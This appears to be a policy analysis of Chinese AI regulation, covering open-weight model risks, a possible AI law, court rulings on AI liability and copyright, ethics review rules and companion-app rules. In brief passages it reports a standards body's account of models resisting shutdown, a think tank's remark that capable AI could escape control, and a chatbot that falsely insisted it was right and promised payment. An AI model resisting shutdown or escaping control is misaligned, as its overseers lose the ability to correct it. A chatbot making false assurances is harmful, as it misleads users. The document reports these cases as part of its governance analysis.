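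The next step is reporting, and the rules depend on who is running the copy and whether anything has gone wrong yet. Once files have leaked, an affected network operator in China may have to report a cybersecurity incident within hours. Before a leak, the closest duty is in China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities, which give makers of network products two days to tell the MIIT about a flaw. It is debatable whether a file of model weights counts as a network product, and even if it does, the duty applies only once the maker knows about the flaw.

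| Where the faulty copy runs | Who must correct it under the AI service rules | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own public chatbot in China | The developer, if the model produces illegal output | The developer, or the CAC by suspending the service |
| Another company's public app in China | That company | The company, the CAC or an app store |
| An internal assistant at a Chinese bank | Nobody, since the rules exempt internal use | The bank, or its regulator under general powers |
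| A server abroad | Nobody, since the rules cover services in China | The user or a foreign authority |

The last two rows show the most serious gap. The CAC could order Chinese websites to remove the model, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy at once. The developer could publish a corrected version, but people might not install it. The AI service rules do not require the developer to trace the companies that adapted the old version, and in many cases it could not do so.

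It's also unclear who would coordinate the response. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight Chinese bodies involved in such matters, including the CAC, the MIIT, the NDRC, the army and the ministries responsible for science, foreign affairs, state security and the police. It finds responsibility similarly unclear in the United States, where no single institution is in charge of evaluating models. Warnings might reach users abroad through a channel for AI incidents, but *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports only that Beijing and Washington agreed in September 2026 to set one up.

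The best time to act on the risks of an open-weight model is before release. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and released the model in stages. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, so that defenders could benefit. The delay allowed time for repairs, but the underlying risk remained because Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

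Officials have so far been willing to accept that risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider any of them an unacceptable danger, and notes that China gains goodwill and influence from sharing them. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials were considering export restrictions that might cover open-weight models. Their concerns included the theft and leaking of Chinese technology, which has little to do with model safety. By late October China had new export controls on AI, and Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

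### How worried are officials about severe risks?

People who follow Chinese AI policy disagree about what this activity means. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, makes the optimistic case, citing official statements, standards that address catastrophic risks, the treatment of AI safety as a national security matter and a growing number of Chinese researchers working on the same problems as their Western colleagues. Concordia AI promotes AI safety work in China and has an interest in showing that it is succeeding, but the documents it relies on are real and mostly public.

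The other camp looks at what officials and companies do day to day. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on a visit to the July 2026 World AI Conference, concludes that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. It finds that regulators focus more on politically sensitive content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Some of its sources blamed American limits on chip exports for leaving labs with too little computing power for tests. That may be partly true, but the argument also suits companies that want the chips.

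Xi's speech at the same conference can support either side. It contained his first known reference to "loss of control" of AI specifically. A contributor to DigiChina calls this new and interesting, but warns that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The contributor doubts that China's leaders are worried about AI systems with aims of their own. The think tank that tested coding models partly supports this doubt. It acknowledges that highly capable AI could escape control, but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considers such an escape unlikely in the near term.

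Documents from September 2026 weaken the sceptics' claim that the regulators care only about political content. That month the CAC flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to Concordia AI, and TC260 published its account of models that resist shutdown. Officials who cared only about political content would have had no reason to write that account. The documents suggest that concern about severe risks has reached the regulator's technical staff, and probably some of its leaders.

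The sceptics are right about developers' duties: neither the framework nor the filing standard requires a Chinese developer to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

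## Will China pass a comprehensive AI law, and who would be liable for harm?

An AI law from the legislature could require tests for severe risks, cover internal uses that the CAC's rules exempt, and settle who pays when an AI system harms someone. In early November 2026 China had no such law, although several government and Party bodies had promised to advance one. China seems more likely than not to pass one before the plan ends in 2030. For now, courts are deciding questions of ownership and liability case by case, mostly under general civil and copyright law.

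### How the AI law slipped down the agenda

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the NPC Standing Committee. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, took the 2024 entry to mean that the Standing Committee would receive the draft that year. It did not, and the public has never seen an official text.

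In 2025 the State Council stopped naming a specific law and promised only to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) observed that an AI law had not moved up the State Council's priorities. The Standing Committee's plan for that year included the law as a preliminary project, according to BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. That status commits the legislature to very little.

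Some NPC deputies argued that AI was spreading so fast that China needed a single legal framework for it. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) dates the announcement of their motion to June 2025 and lists state funding and favourable financial policies among the motion's aims. But deputies submitted 268 bills at that year's session, and most such bills do not advance quickly. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, an NPC Observer newsletter, counts the AI law among recurring proposals on which the legislature's committees had offered no meaningful update.

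### What scholars have proposed

Without an official draft, the best guides to what a Chinese AI law might contain are two unofficial proposals that legal scholars published in spring 2024. The more detailed one appeared on 16 March on the social media account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has its full English text under the title *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

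The scholars' draft has 96 articles and centres on a category called "critical AI". This covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build products) above a certain threshold of computing power, size or use. Regulators would set that threshold.

Under the draft, a provider has seven working days to register a product once regulators designate it as critical AI. Developers and providers must assess the product's risks at least once a year, name a person responsible for its safety, tell users about the dangers they find, and keep an emergency plan ready. Regulators can inspect at random and must organise regular emergency drills. The draft therefore supplies much of the detail missing from the plan's sentence on monitoring, warning and response, including the drills that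 Miao Wei was still asking for two years later.

Three other provisions would change existing practice considerably. Government bodies could use AI decisions only as a reference in administrative action, which would restrain the police uses that AI Plus promotes. If an AI decision seriously affected someone's interests, they could demand an explanation and a new decision with human involvement. For serious violations, regulators could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover, compared with a maximum of 100,000 yuan under the rules on recommendation algorithms.

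An article in the draft would require developers of AGI to use "value alignment" and other technical means to make their systems safe, assess them regularly and report the results to regulators. AGORA's text defines AGI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. That would include today's leading chatbots, so the duties would apply immediately. But the article doesn't specify which dangers developers should test for or which results should stop a release.

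A more serious weakness is that the draft would exempt scientific research on AI and free and open-source AI. A company training a powerful model could call the work research until it launched a product, and it could give the finished weights away without meeting any of these duties. The draft would therefore leave the faulty-model problem from the previous section almost unchanged.

The other proposal, Model Law 2.0, came from a group of legal institutes and universities in April 2024. Akin Gump reports that it would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest, so that most companies would avoid heavy compliance costs. Licensing is the stronger tool for severe risks because a regulator can refuse permission before anyone is hurt. The level of protection would depend on which activities regulators put on the list.

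### The Cybersecurity Law's AI article

The legislature has so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. AI was spreading rapidly at the time. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) put the number of generative AI users in China at 515 million in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier.

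The new article commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building infrastructure such as computing power and training data. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, and tightening safety supervision. A second paragraph encourages the use of AI to protect networks. All of these commitments fall on the state, so the article gives companies no new duties, as Concordia AI concluded.

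Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, values the article more highly. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, Zhi calls the article a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. That is generous but partly fair, because a future CAC rule on risk monitoring could cite the article as its basis in higher-ranking law.

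The legislature can add real duties to existing laws. In August 2026, for example, the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would establish a safety system for self-driving cars (*People's Daily*, 2026).

### What officials promised in 2026

Official promises became firmer during 2026, though the bodies making them did not all move at the same speed.

| Date | Source of the promise | What it promised |
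|---|---|---|
| 9 March | NPC Standing Committee's work report | Stronger legislative research on AI |
| March | Justice minister He Rong | Faster study of legislation on AI and other fields |
| 11 May | NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan | Research and drafting, with review if circumstances allow |
| 11 May | State Council's legislative plan | Faster work on comprehensive AI legislation |
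| 23 October | National Informatization Plan | Foundational legislation on AI and four other subjects |
| 3 November | NDRC official Wang Ruomeng | Faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

AI Safety in China noted in March that the work report's language was almost the same as a year earlier. It translated He Rong's pledge as "accelerate research and legislation", which is slightly too strong. In the Chinese that Caixin quotes, the minister promised to speed up the study of legislation, which is much easier than speeding up legislation itself.

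Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) announced two plans in May that differ on AI legislation. The National People's Congress schedule lists 34 bills for the Standing Committee to review in 2026, and none is on AI. The schedule places AI legislation in a lower tier of preparatory projects, after 22 other laws to write or revise, and gives it no title. The Standing Committee can add bills that the Party leadership wants for developing new industries, so an AI bill could still appear without warning.

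The State Council went further, promising to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms, supply-chain security and major uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 27 May, Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng included the comprehensive legislation in the government's work for the year, according to the Global Times website.

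This difference is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the State Council and its ministries usually write bills of this kind, and the Standing Committee has little reason to reserve time for a text that isn't ready. The committee also has plenty of other work. Xinhua's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) reports that the committee considered 40 drafts and adopted 24 in the past year.

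Headlines have sometimes overstated progress towards an AI law. In July the technology site IT Home (2026) announced that the NDRC would speed up the "AI Law". In the remarks the article quotes, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, discusses risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response but does not mention a law.

The October promise carries more weight because it comes from the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which issued the National Informatization Plan, according to Beijing News' *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). The CAC is that commission's office, so the promise has the backing of both the Party and the main AI regulator. The plan promises to "advance" foundational AI legislation, alongside laws on the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online violence. It promises only more legislative research on driverless vehicles and the low-altitude economy.

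Eleven days later Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made the year's strongest statement on a comprehensive law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang told a press conference the government would review its experience of governing AI and speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law to support the rest of the system. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole AI lifecycle. Caixin added on 4 November that China had no unified national AI law, and this still appeared to be the case at the start of December.

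In March, AI Safety in China judged that China was more likely to keep adding to existing laws than to pass a comprehensive AI law. That forecast was right for 2026, but it now looks too pessimistic for the whole period to 2030, since the cabinet, the planning ministry and a Party commission have all committed to a comprehensive law. Passing one in 2027 would still be fast, because the Standing Committee normally reads a new bill three times and asks the public for comments, and it cannot begin until it receives a draft.

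### One law or many smaller ones?

Zhi Zhenfeng makes the fullest case for waiting to pass a comprehensive law. According to Zhi, China's small, quick laws and rules have dealt effectively with real problems, such as the abuse of facial recognition. Zhi also argues that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could become a set of vague principles. Meanwhile, the drafters of a later national law could learn from court cases and local experiments. Zhi favors writing that law once officials understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work.

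AI may never meet the first of these conditions. It changed a great deal in 2026 and will keep changing while legislators study it, so requiring full understanding before passing a law could justify delaying one indefinitely. Zhi does not argue for indefinite delay, and expects the present system of filing, transparency management and security assessment to move into higher-ranking law at a suitable time.

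Dai Xin, a Peking University law professor interviewed alongside Zhi, has a more useful answer to the worry about vagueness. Dai would have a law focus on a framework that sets out the values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, and which body decides what, by which procedure. Such a law would go out of date slowly because the technical detail would stay in rules and standards. It could also settle who takes charge in an AI emergency, which separate rules from different ministries are unlikely to do. The scholars' draft only partly attempts this. It sets up a national coordination mechanism but divides supervision among the departments responsible for each field.

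Zhang Linghan's defence of progressive regulation, described earlier, supports Zhi's side, while the deputies behind the 2025 motion want a unified law. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, was noncommittal in an interview with Global Times (2026), calling AI legislation a worldwide problem that required balancing regulating and safeguarding.

Wang's statement in November suggests that the government wants both a comprehensive law and separate rules on data, algorithms and particular uses. The more important disagreement is therefore about what the comprehensive law should contain. Its working title refers to AI's "healthy development", and Zhi wants the law to give prominence to encouraging innovation. Even the scholars' draft has 18 articles on promoting AI, covering subjects such as computing power, tax credits and worker training. If ministries and companies negotiate the duties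 out of the law but keep the promotional measures, China could end up with a longer version of the Cybersecurity Law's AI article.

Unlike the existing piecemeal rules, a strong comprehensive law could cover internal uses, government bodies and models still in development, and could impose fines large enough to matter to a big company. On balance, the case for a single law is stronger, provided it contains such provisions. A weak comprehensive law might be worse than none, because officials could cite it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

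### Who owns what an AI system produces?

The plan only promises to explore rules on rights in AI output, but Chinese courts have already had to decide such cases. The best-known ruling came from the Beijing Internet Court in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used the picture to illustrate an article without asking. The court found that Li had made enough personal choices, through prompts and settings, for the picture to count as an original work with Li as its author. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

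A court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, later reached the opposite result. The claimant had used another generator, Midjourney, to design a butterfly-shaped children's chair, and a company had made similar chairs. The court rejected the claim because it found too little original human contribution in the prompts and the claimant could not reproduce the steps that had led to the image.

These rulings had different outcomes, but in both cases the court treated copyright as a reward for a person's creative choices. The claimants differed in how well they could prove those choices. Anyone in China who wants to own the copyright in an AI-made picture would be wise to keep the prompts and drafts. Neither ruling binds other courts, so another judge could apply a different standard.

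The scholars' draft would write much the same approach into law. The AGORA text protects output that meets the ordinary conditions for copyright or a patent, in proportion to the user's contribution, and only a person or an organisation can hold the right. The provider and the user can agree on who owns the output. Without a clear agreement, it belongs to the user, who must disclose that AI produced most of it. This default favours individuals over large platforms, though a platform could reverse it in its terms of service, which few people read.

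In September 2026 the government released a five-year plan for intellectual property, one of the thematic plans. According to Xinhua's *China to bolster IP protection in emerging fields including AI* (2026), the government promises in the plan to refine the rules for algorithms and AI-generated content. "Refine" is slightly firmer than the earlier "explore", but the report doesn't indicate who would own the content.

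China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) calls the plan a fundamental shift because it would protect algorithms, data sets and computing models from the start of research, rather than only once a product is finished. The China National Intellectual Property Administration is also revising its standards for examining patents on AI and related technologies. This part of the plan mostly benefits companies that build AI, and it could undermine safety if they use stronger claims over algorithms and data to keep outside testers away.

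### Who pays when AI causes harm?

The plan's other "explore" clause concerns the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users. A Hangzhou Internet Court ruling on a chatbot's false statement became public in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

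The court dismissed the claim. It held that a chatbot is not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court found that the company had taken reasonable precautions. The result seems fair for a wrong answer about a campus. But if courts apply the same rule to more serious harm, an injured person will have to show what a company did wrong with a system whose workings even its developers may not understand.

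Companies do lose lawsuits when their precautions are poor. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose paying users could generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court held the website responsible for copyright infringement even though it used another company's model, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan and block prompts that produced the character. It faulted the website for lacking a complaints channel, adequate warnings and clear labels, all of which the CAC's generative AI rules call for. A company that ignores those rules may therefore be held liable in a civil court even if the regulator never acts.

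The scholars' draft would divide responsibility more systematically. Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses an AI tool to read scans and the tool misses a tumour. The tool probably counts as critical AI because it affects patients' lives. In medicine, the draft allows AI decisions to be used only as a reference, so the doctor is supposed to check the tool's reading.

| Party | When it would have to pay under the scholars' draft |
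|---|---|
| Company that provides the tool | Unless it can prove it was not at fault |
| Hospital, as the user | If it was at fault, for example because nobody checked the scan |
| Company that developed the tool | If it failed in its legal duties and so caused the harm |
| Provider of the underlying foundation model | If it knew, or should have known, of illegal use of the model and did nothing |
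| Provider of an open-source foundation model | Not jointly liable for illegal use by others |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that a provider of critical AI must prove it was not at fault, while a provider of ordinary AI pays if it has failed in its duties. This makes sense because the provider has the test results and the injured person does not. The draft also allows higher, punitive damages against anyone who knew of a significant danger and did nothing, and it lets injured people claim from an insurer. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years also include clearer lines between developers, providers and users, according to an interview in Legal Daily.

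The last row is harder to defend. A volunteer who publishes a small model shouldn't have to answer for everything strangers do with it, but the draft would treat a company worth billions the same way, even if it released a model it knew was good at hacking. A better rule might depend on how capable the model is and what its developer learned in testing.

Liability also does little about the worst dangers. No developer could cover the losses from a major attack on a power grid, so the threat of damages would not fully deter a developer, and potential victims would need protection beforehand. For everyday harm, the courts may issue national guidance before a law passes. Beijing News reports that the National Informatization Plan promises judicial interpretations on AI. The Supreme People's Court issues these to tell lower courts how to apply existing law, and they could settle whether an AI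 service counts as a product without new legislation.

### Training data

The plan promises to establish a system of reasonable use for training data. The scholars' draft contains one possible version. A developer could train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use had a different purpose from the original and did not unreasonably harm the owner or interfere with the material's normal use. The developer would have to mark the source conspicuously.

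This would strongly favour developers. A novelist could not demand payment just because a company had trained a model on their book, but might have a case if the model produced close imitations that replaced the book in the market. The requirement to mark sources would be hard to meet in full for a model trained on billions of pages. A developer could name its main collections, but a list of every work would be very expensive to compile and nearly useless to readers.

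The filing standard's rule against copying from websites that forbid automated collection only partly protects authors, because a pirate site may allow copying of novels it has no right to publish.

Zhi thinks Chinese law is least developed on data and that these gaps hold the industry back most, and wants rules on lawful training, data ownership and profit sharing. Some administrative work has begun. The National Data Administration's tasks for 2026, reported by the *People's Daily* in May, include a unified national system for registering data property rights and campaigns to supply more and better data for AI. A register could help developers find someone to buy data from, but it would not settle whether they need to buy it at all.

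The government's goals for copyright may also conflict with its goals for AI. The intellectual property plan aims to raise the copyright industries' share of GDP to 7.53 per cent by 2030 and to strengthen protection for online literature, games and video, Xinhua reports. AI Plus, however, depends on cheap and plentiful training data. Letting developers use novels and films without paying would deprive the companies that make them of a source of income, but if developers must pay, large firms can afford it much more easily than the start-ups that the plan aims to help. Because the government has promised to "establish" a system, officials will have to choose between these interests, or divide the cost, well before they finish exploring who is responsible for what the models produce.

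## What do the plan's ethical guidelines require in practice?

The plan calls only for better "ethical guidelines" and does not turn them into duties. Two sets of ministerial rules do that, one from 2023 for all of science and technology and one from March 2026 for AI alone. Ethics review is supposed to happen while a project is still a proposal, and both sets of rules rely mainly on committees inside the organisations that do the work. They can also cover work that the CAC's generative AI rules exempt, such as training a model that the public never uses.

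### The 2023 rules

The science ministry and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for the Ethics Review of Science and Technology (Trial)* in 2023, and they took effect that December. An organisation that works in a field such as medicine, the life sciences or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The rules don't define "sensitive", so a company that trains a model to sort invoices could reasonably decide it doesn't need a committee. An organisation without one can commission another organisation's committee to review its projects.

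A committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, experts in fields such as ethics and law, and someone from outside the organisation. Five must attend a normal review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision. The committee approves the project, requires changes or refuses it, usually within 30 days.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The national list has seven types of project, four of them in biology and medicine, such as creating new species. The other three concern AI:

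- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

If a company wants to develop software that adjusts hospital ventilators without waiting for a doctor, the project falls under the third type. The project's leader applies to the company's committee, and if the committee gives preliminary approval, the company applies to the province for the second review. The province appoints at least five experts from outside the committee, and two-thirds of them must agree. They have about 30 days, so the whole process should take roughly two months. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion and checks the project at least every six months.

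If the committee refuses approval, it must give reasons. The company's researchers can appeal, but only to the same committee. Going ahead without approval breaks the rules, but the rules set no fines of their own, and any punishment comes under other laws.

### The 2026 measures for AI

MIIT and nine other bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, eight days after the NPC approved the plan. The measures took effect at once, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced them on 3 April. MIIT had already published a draft in August 2025, about seven months before the plan was approved. That draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), listed eleven issuing bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the central bank.

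Under the final text, a committee judges a project on human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Of these, controllability is the closest to the frontier risks that the plan leaves out. To assess it, the committee has to consider whether the system can handle extreme conditions, whether users can step in and control its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

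The final version differs from the draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that need one under the 2023 rules |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Monitoring and early warning | Not part of the application | The applicant must describe its measures |
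| Outside service centres | No ban on reviewing a project twice | May not do both the first and second reviews of a project |
| Privacy | No separate test | A separate test |

Most of these changes make the rules stricter, but the one on misuse weakens them considerably. The main danger of a model that is good at chemistry or hacking is that criminals could misuse it, and under the final text a developer can submit a complete application without discussing that risk. A committee could still raise it when weighing a project's risks against its benefits.

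The article on ethics committees translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* refers back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only for sensitive research. The piece's introduction overstates this requirement, saying that all universities, research institutions and companies developing AI must set one up. It also says that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms, but no article requires that.

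The measures keep the three AI entries on the expert review list, but a project may be exempt if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. In its published explanation, MIIT presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The 2023 rules had a similar exemption for projects subject to "administrative approval and other" controls, but did not mention filing.

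This exception could exempt many projects of the second type from expert review, because services that can mobilise public opinion must file with the CAC. The exception reasonably avoids duplicate paperwork, but the filing tests deal mostly with a chatbot's answers. An expert panel could ask broader questions, such as whether anyone should build the system at all.

### Can a committee judge its own employer?

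An in-house committee depends for its staff, offices and budget on the organisation whose projects it reviews. Most of its members may be colleagues of the applicants, and at an AI company they may own shares that would lose value if the committee rejected an important model.

The rules contain several safeguards against this. Committee members must withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, and authorities can punish them for fraud, favouritism or neglect. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and report on their work every year. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach. The second review includes experts from outside the committee, and service centres cannot review the same project twice, which keeps the two stages separate.

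These safeguards are real, but they leave the employer with a great deal of control. The rules require outside members without setting a number, so one may be enough, and a single outsider can object but can't block a two-thirds majority. The in-house committee, which may have a conflict of interest, also decides whether a project belongs on the expert review list, and therefore whether outsiders see it. The organisation investigates its own staff's violations first, although a higher authority takes over if the organisation itself or its head is under suspicion.

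The new service centres could be more independent because they have no stake in a client's product, though a centre that relies on fees would have a reason to keep its clients happy. Provinces and ministries can set up these centres within existing institutions to review projects for organisations that have no committee or whose committee is not able to review them. A company with a competent committee does not have to use a centre.

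In-house reviewers understand the technology, can see unpublished data and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. Their review is probably good enough for a university's study of how pupils use a tutoring program, but it is much less convincing for a company's most powerful model, where refusal could cost the company a lot of money. The rules would be more credible if committees had to publish how many projects they refused or changed, and if a provincial body could overrule an approval even when a project was not on the list.

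### The city trials

On 9 May 2026 MIIT announced a trial of ethics review and services in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the problems that prompted the trial. The tasks include helping organisations set up committees, exploring service centres and building a national network to monitor ethics risks.

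According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province nominated one or two cities for the trial, which ran from 1 June to 30 November. Participants were to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases, and provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews. MIIT planned to check progress every month. Regions that did well could expect publicity, favourable policies and funding.

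Three expert reviews in six months is a low minimum, which suggests that MIIT expected few projects to reach that stage. The rewards could also discourage careful review, because a city that wants to attract AI companies and impress MIIT gains more from many quick reviews than from a few difficult refusals.

The trials were under way by late August. Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, told a press conference that the government was organising reviews and services in multiple cities, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). The article gives no figures for projects reviewed, changed or refused. The cities' summary reports were due only after the trial ended, so any early claim of success would be based on activity rather than results.

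### Companion apps

The government both promotes AI companions and worries about them. The plan's Box 10 encourages "companionship-oriented" applications, and the State Council's 2025 guidance on AI Plus had already called for developing them faster. Regulators feared that people would become dependent on software that is always available and never disagrees. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over a fifth said they wanted AI as their only conversation partner. This is weak evidence of dependence, because the minors were only agreeing with a sentence in a survey.

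The CAC published draft rules in the last days of 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft left unclear whether it covered only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final Interim Measures on human-like interaction services are clearer. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction.

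The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The NDRC had led the drafting of the plan, so it was behind both the plan's encouragement and the rules' limits. The rules also support the orderly expansion of such services in childcare, companionship for the elderly and help for people with special needs, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

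**Emotional dependence.** Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage addiction or manipulate users' emotions to push them into harmful decisions. They may not design a service to replace real social contact. When users show signs of dependence, the service must remind them that the conversation is AI-generated. It must also remind users of the time they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. Xinhua describes this as a general duty, while Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to signs of dependence. The service must let users leave when they ask, without pleading for more conversation.

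Nobody may offer a minor a virtual partner or a virtual relative. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must take steps to identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, read summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending. These controls could protect a young child well, but a 17-year-old who wants to talk about trouble at home may stop confiding in the service, which is a real loss if there is nobody else to tell.

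**Crisis response.** If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or a risk of major financial loss, the provider must intervene and quickly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to collect those contacts in advance. The duty could save lives, but the emergency contact will sometimes be someone the user fears, and the duty depends on software correctly distinguishing real despair from a dark joke or role-play.

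Providers must also assess the safety of a service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must send the results to the provincial internet regulator, and app stores must check that providers have done so. Fines reach 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. As with the older AI rules, an order to close the service is a much bigger threat than a fine.

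### How companies and users reacted

The largest companies withdrew before the rules took effect. Tencent removed the companion feature from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would disable the features in Doubao and Qwen that let users build their own characters, and users protested. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Alibaba gave Qwen users less than a week before the first shutdown, after which they would lose their old conversations.

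The companies shut down more than the rules required. People had also used these features to make tutors and work assistants, which the rules largely do not restrict. Separating the permitted characters from the restricted ones would have taken time, and removing everything was presumably safer for a general chatbot with a huge audience. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports warnings from some companies that rigid rules would hold back innovation.

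AI companions remained available in China after the withdrawals. Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, and gave them until 15 October to move their data. Operators of other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. A specialist app with age checks is probably safer for such conversations than a general chatbot that children use for homework, but adults now have to link their identity to some of the most private things they write.

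ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Her distress supports the regulators' view that these attachments are strong, but it also shows that ending one abruptly can cause harm. A longer notice period and a simple way to save conversations would have reduced that harm.

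The columnist Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that the rules address the problem only superficially and that policymakers should do more for people who seek comfort from AI. This criticism of the policy as a whole is fair, though a regulation on apps could hardly provide the friends or counsellors that lonely people lack.

The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) make narrower criticisms of the rules. They find the definitions imprecise and the position of the regulated companies unclear, and they want direct and indirect providers of AI companions to have different duties. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable users by age alone. Minors and the elderly get special protections, but a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the general ones. Dong and Wang would also consider users' mental condition.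 That would direct help to the people who most need it, but providers would have to ask about users' mental health or infer it from their conversations, and would then hold far more sensitive information about them than they do now.

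## What does the plan do about AI's effect on jobs?

AI Safety in China notes that AI's effect on jobs is a "distinct and prominent concern" that recurs across the plan's chapters. The plan gives it more space than any other social risk of AI. In October 2026, the State Council's General Office followed up with detailed guidelines that place substantial demands on local governments but very few on employers.

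### The employment clauses

Chapter 13 calls for strengthening AI's "employment-creating potential". Chapter 41, on employment, is more guarded and commits the state to respond "in a holistic way" to the effects of external changes and of new technologies such as AI. Box 18 adds a mechanism for surveying AI's effect on employment, along with support for keeping jobs, retraining people who have to change occupation and helping them find work.

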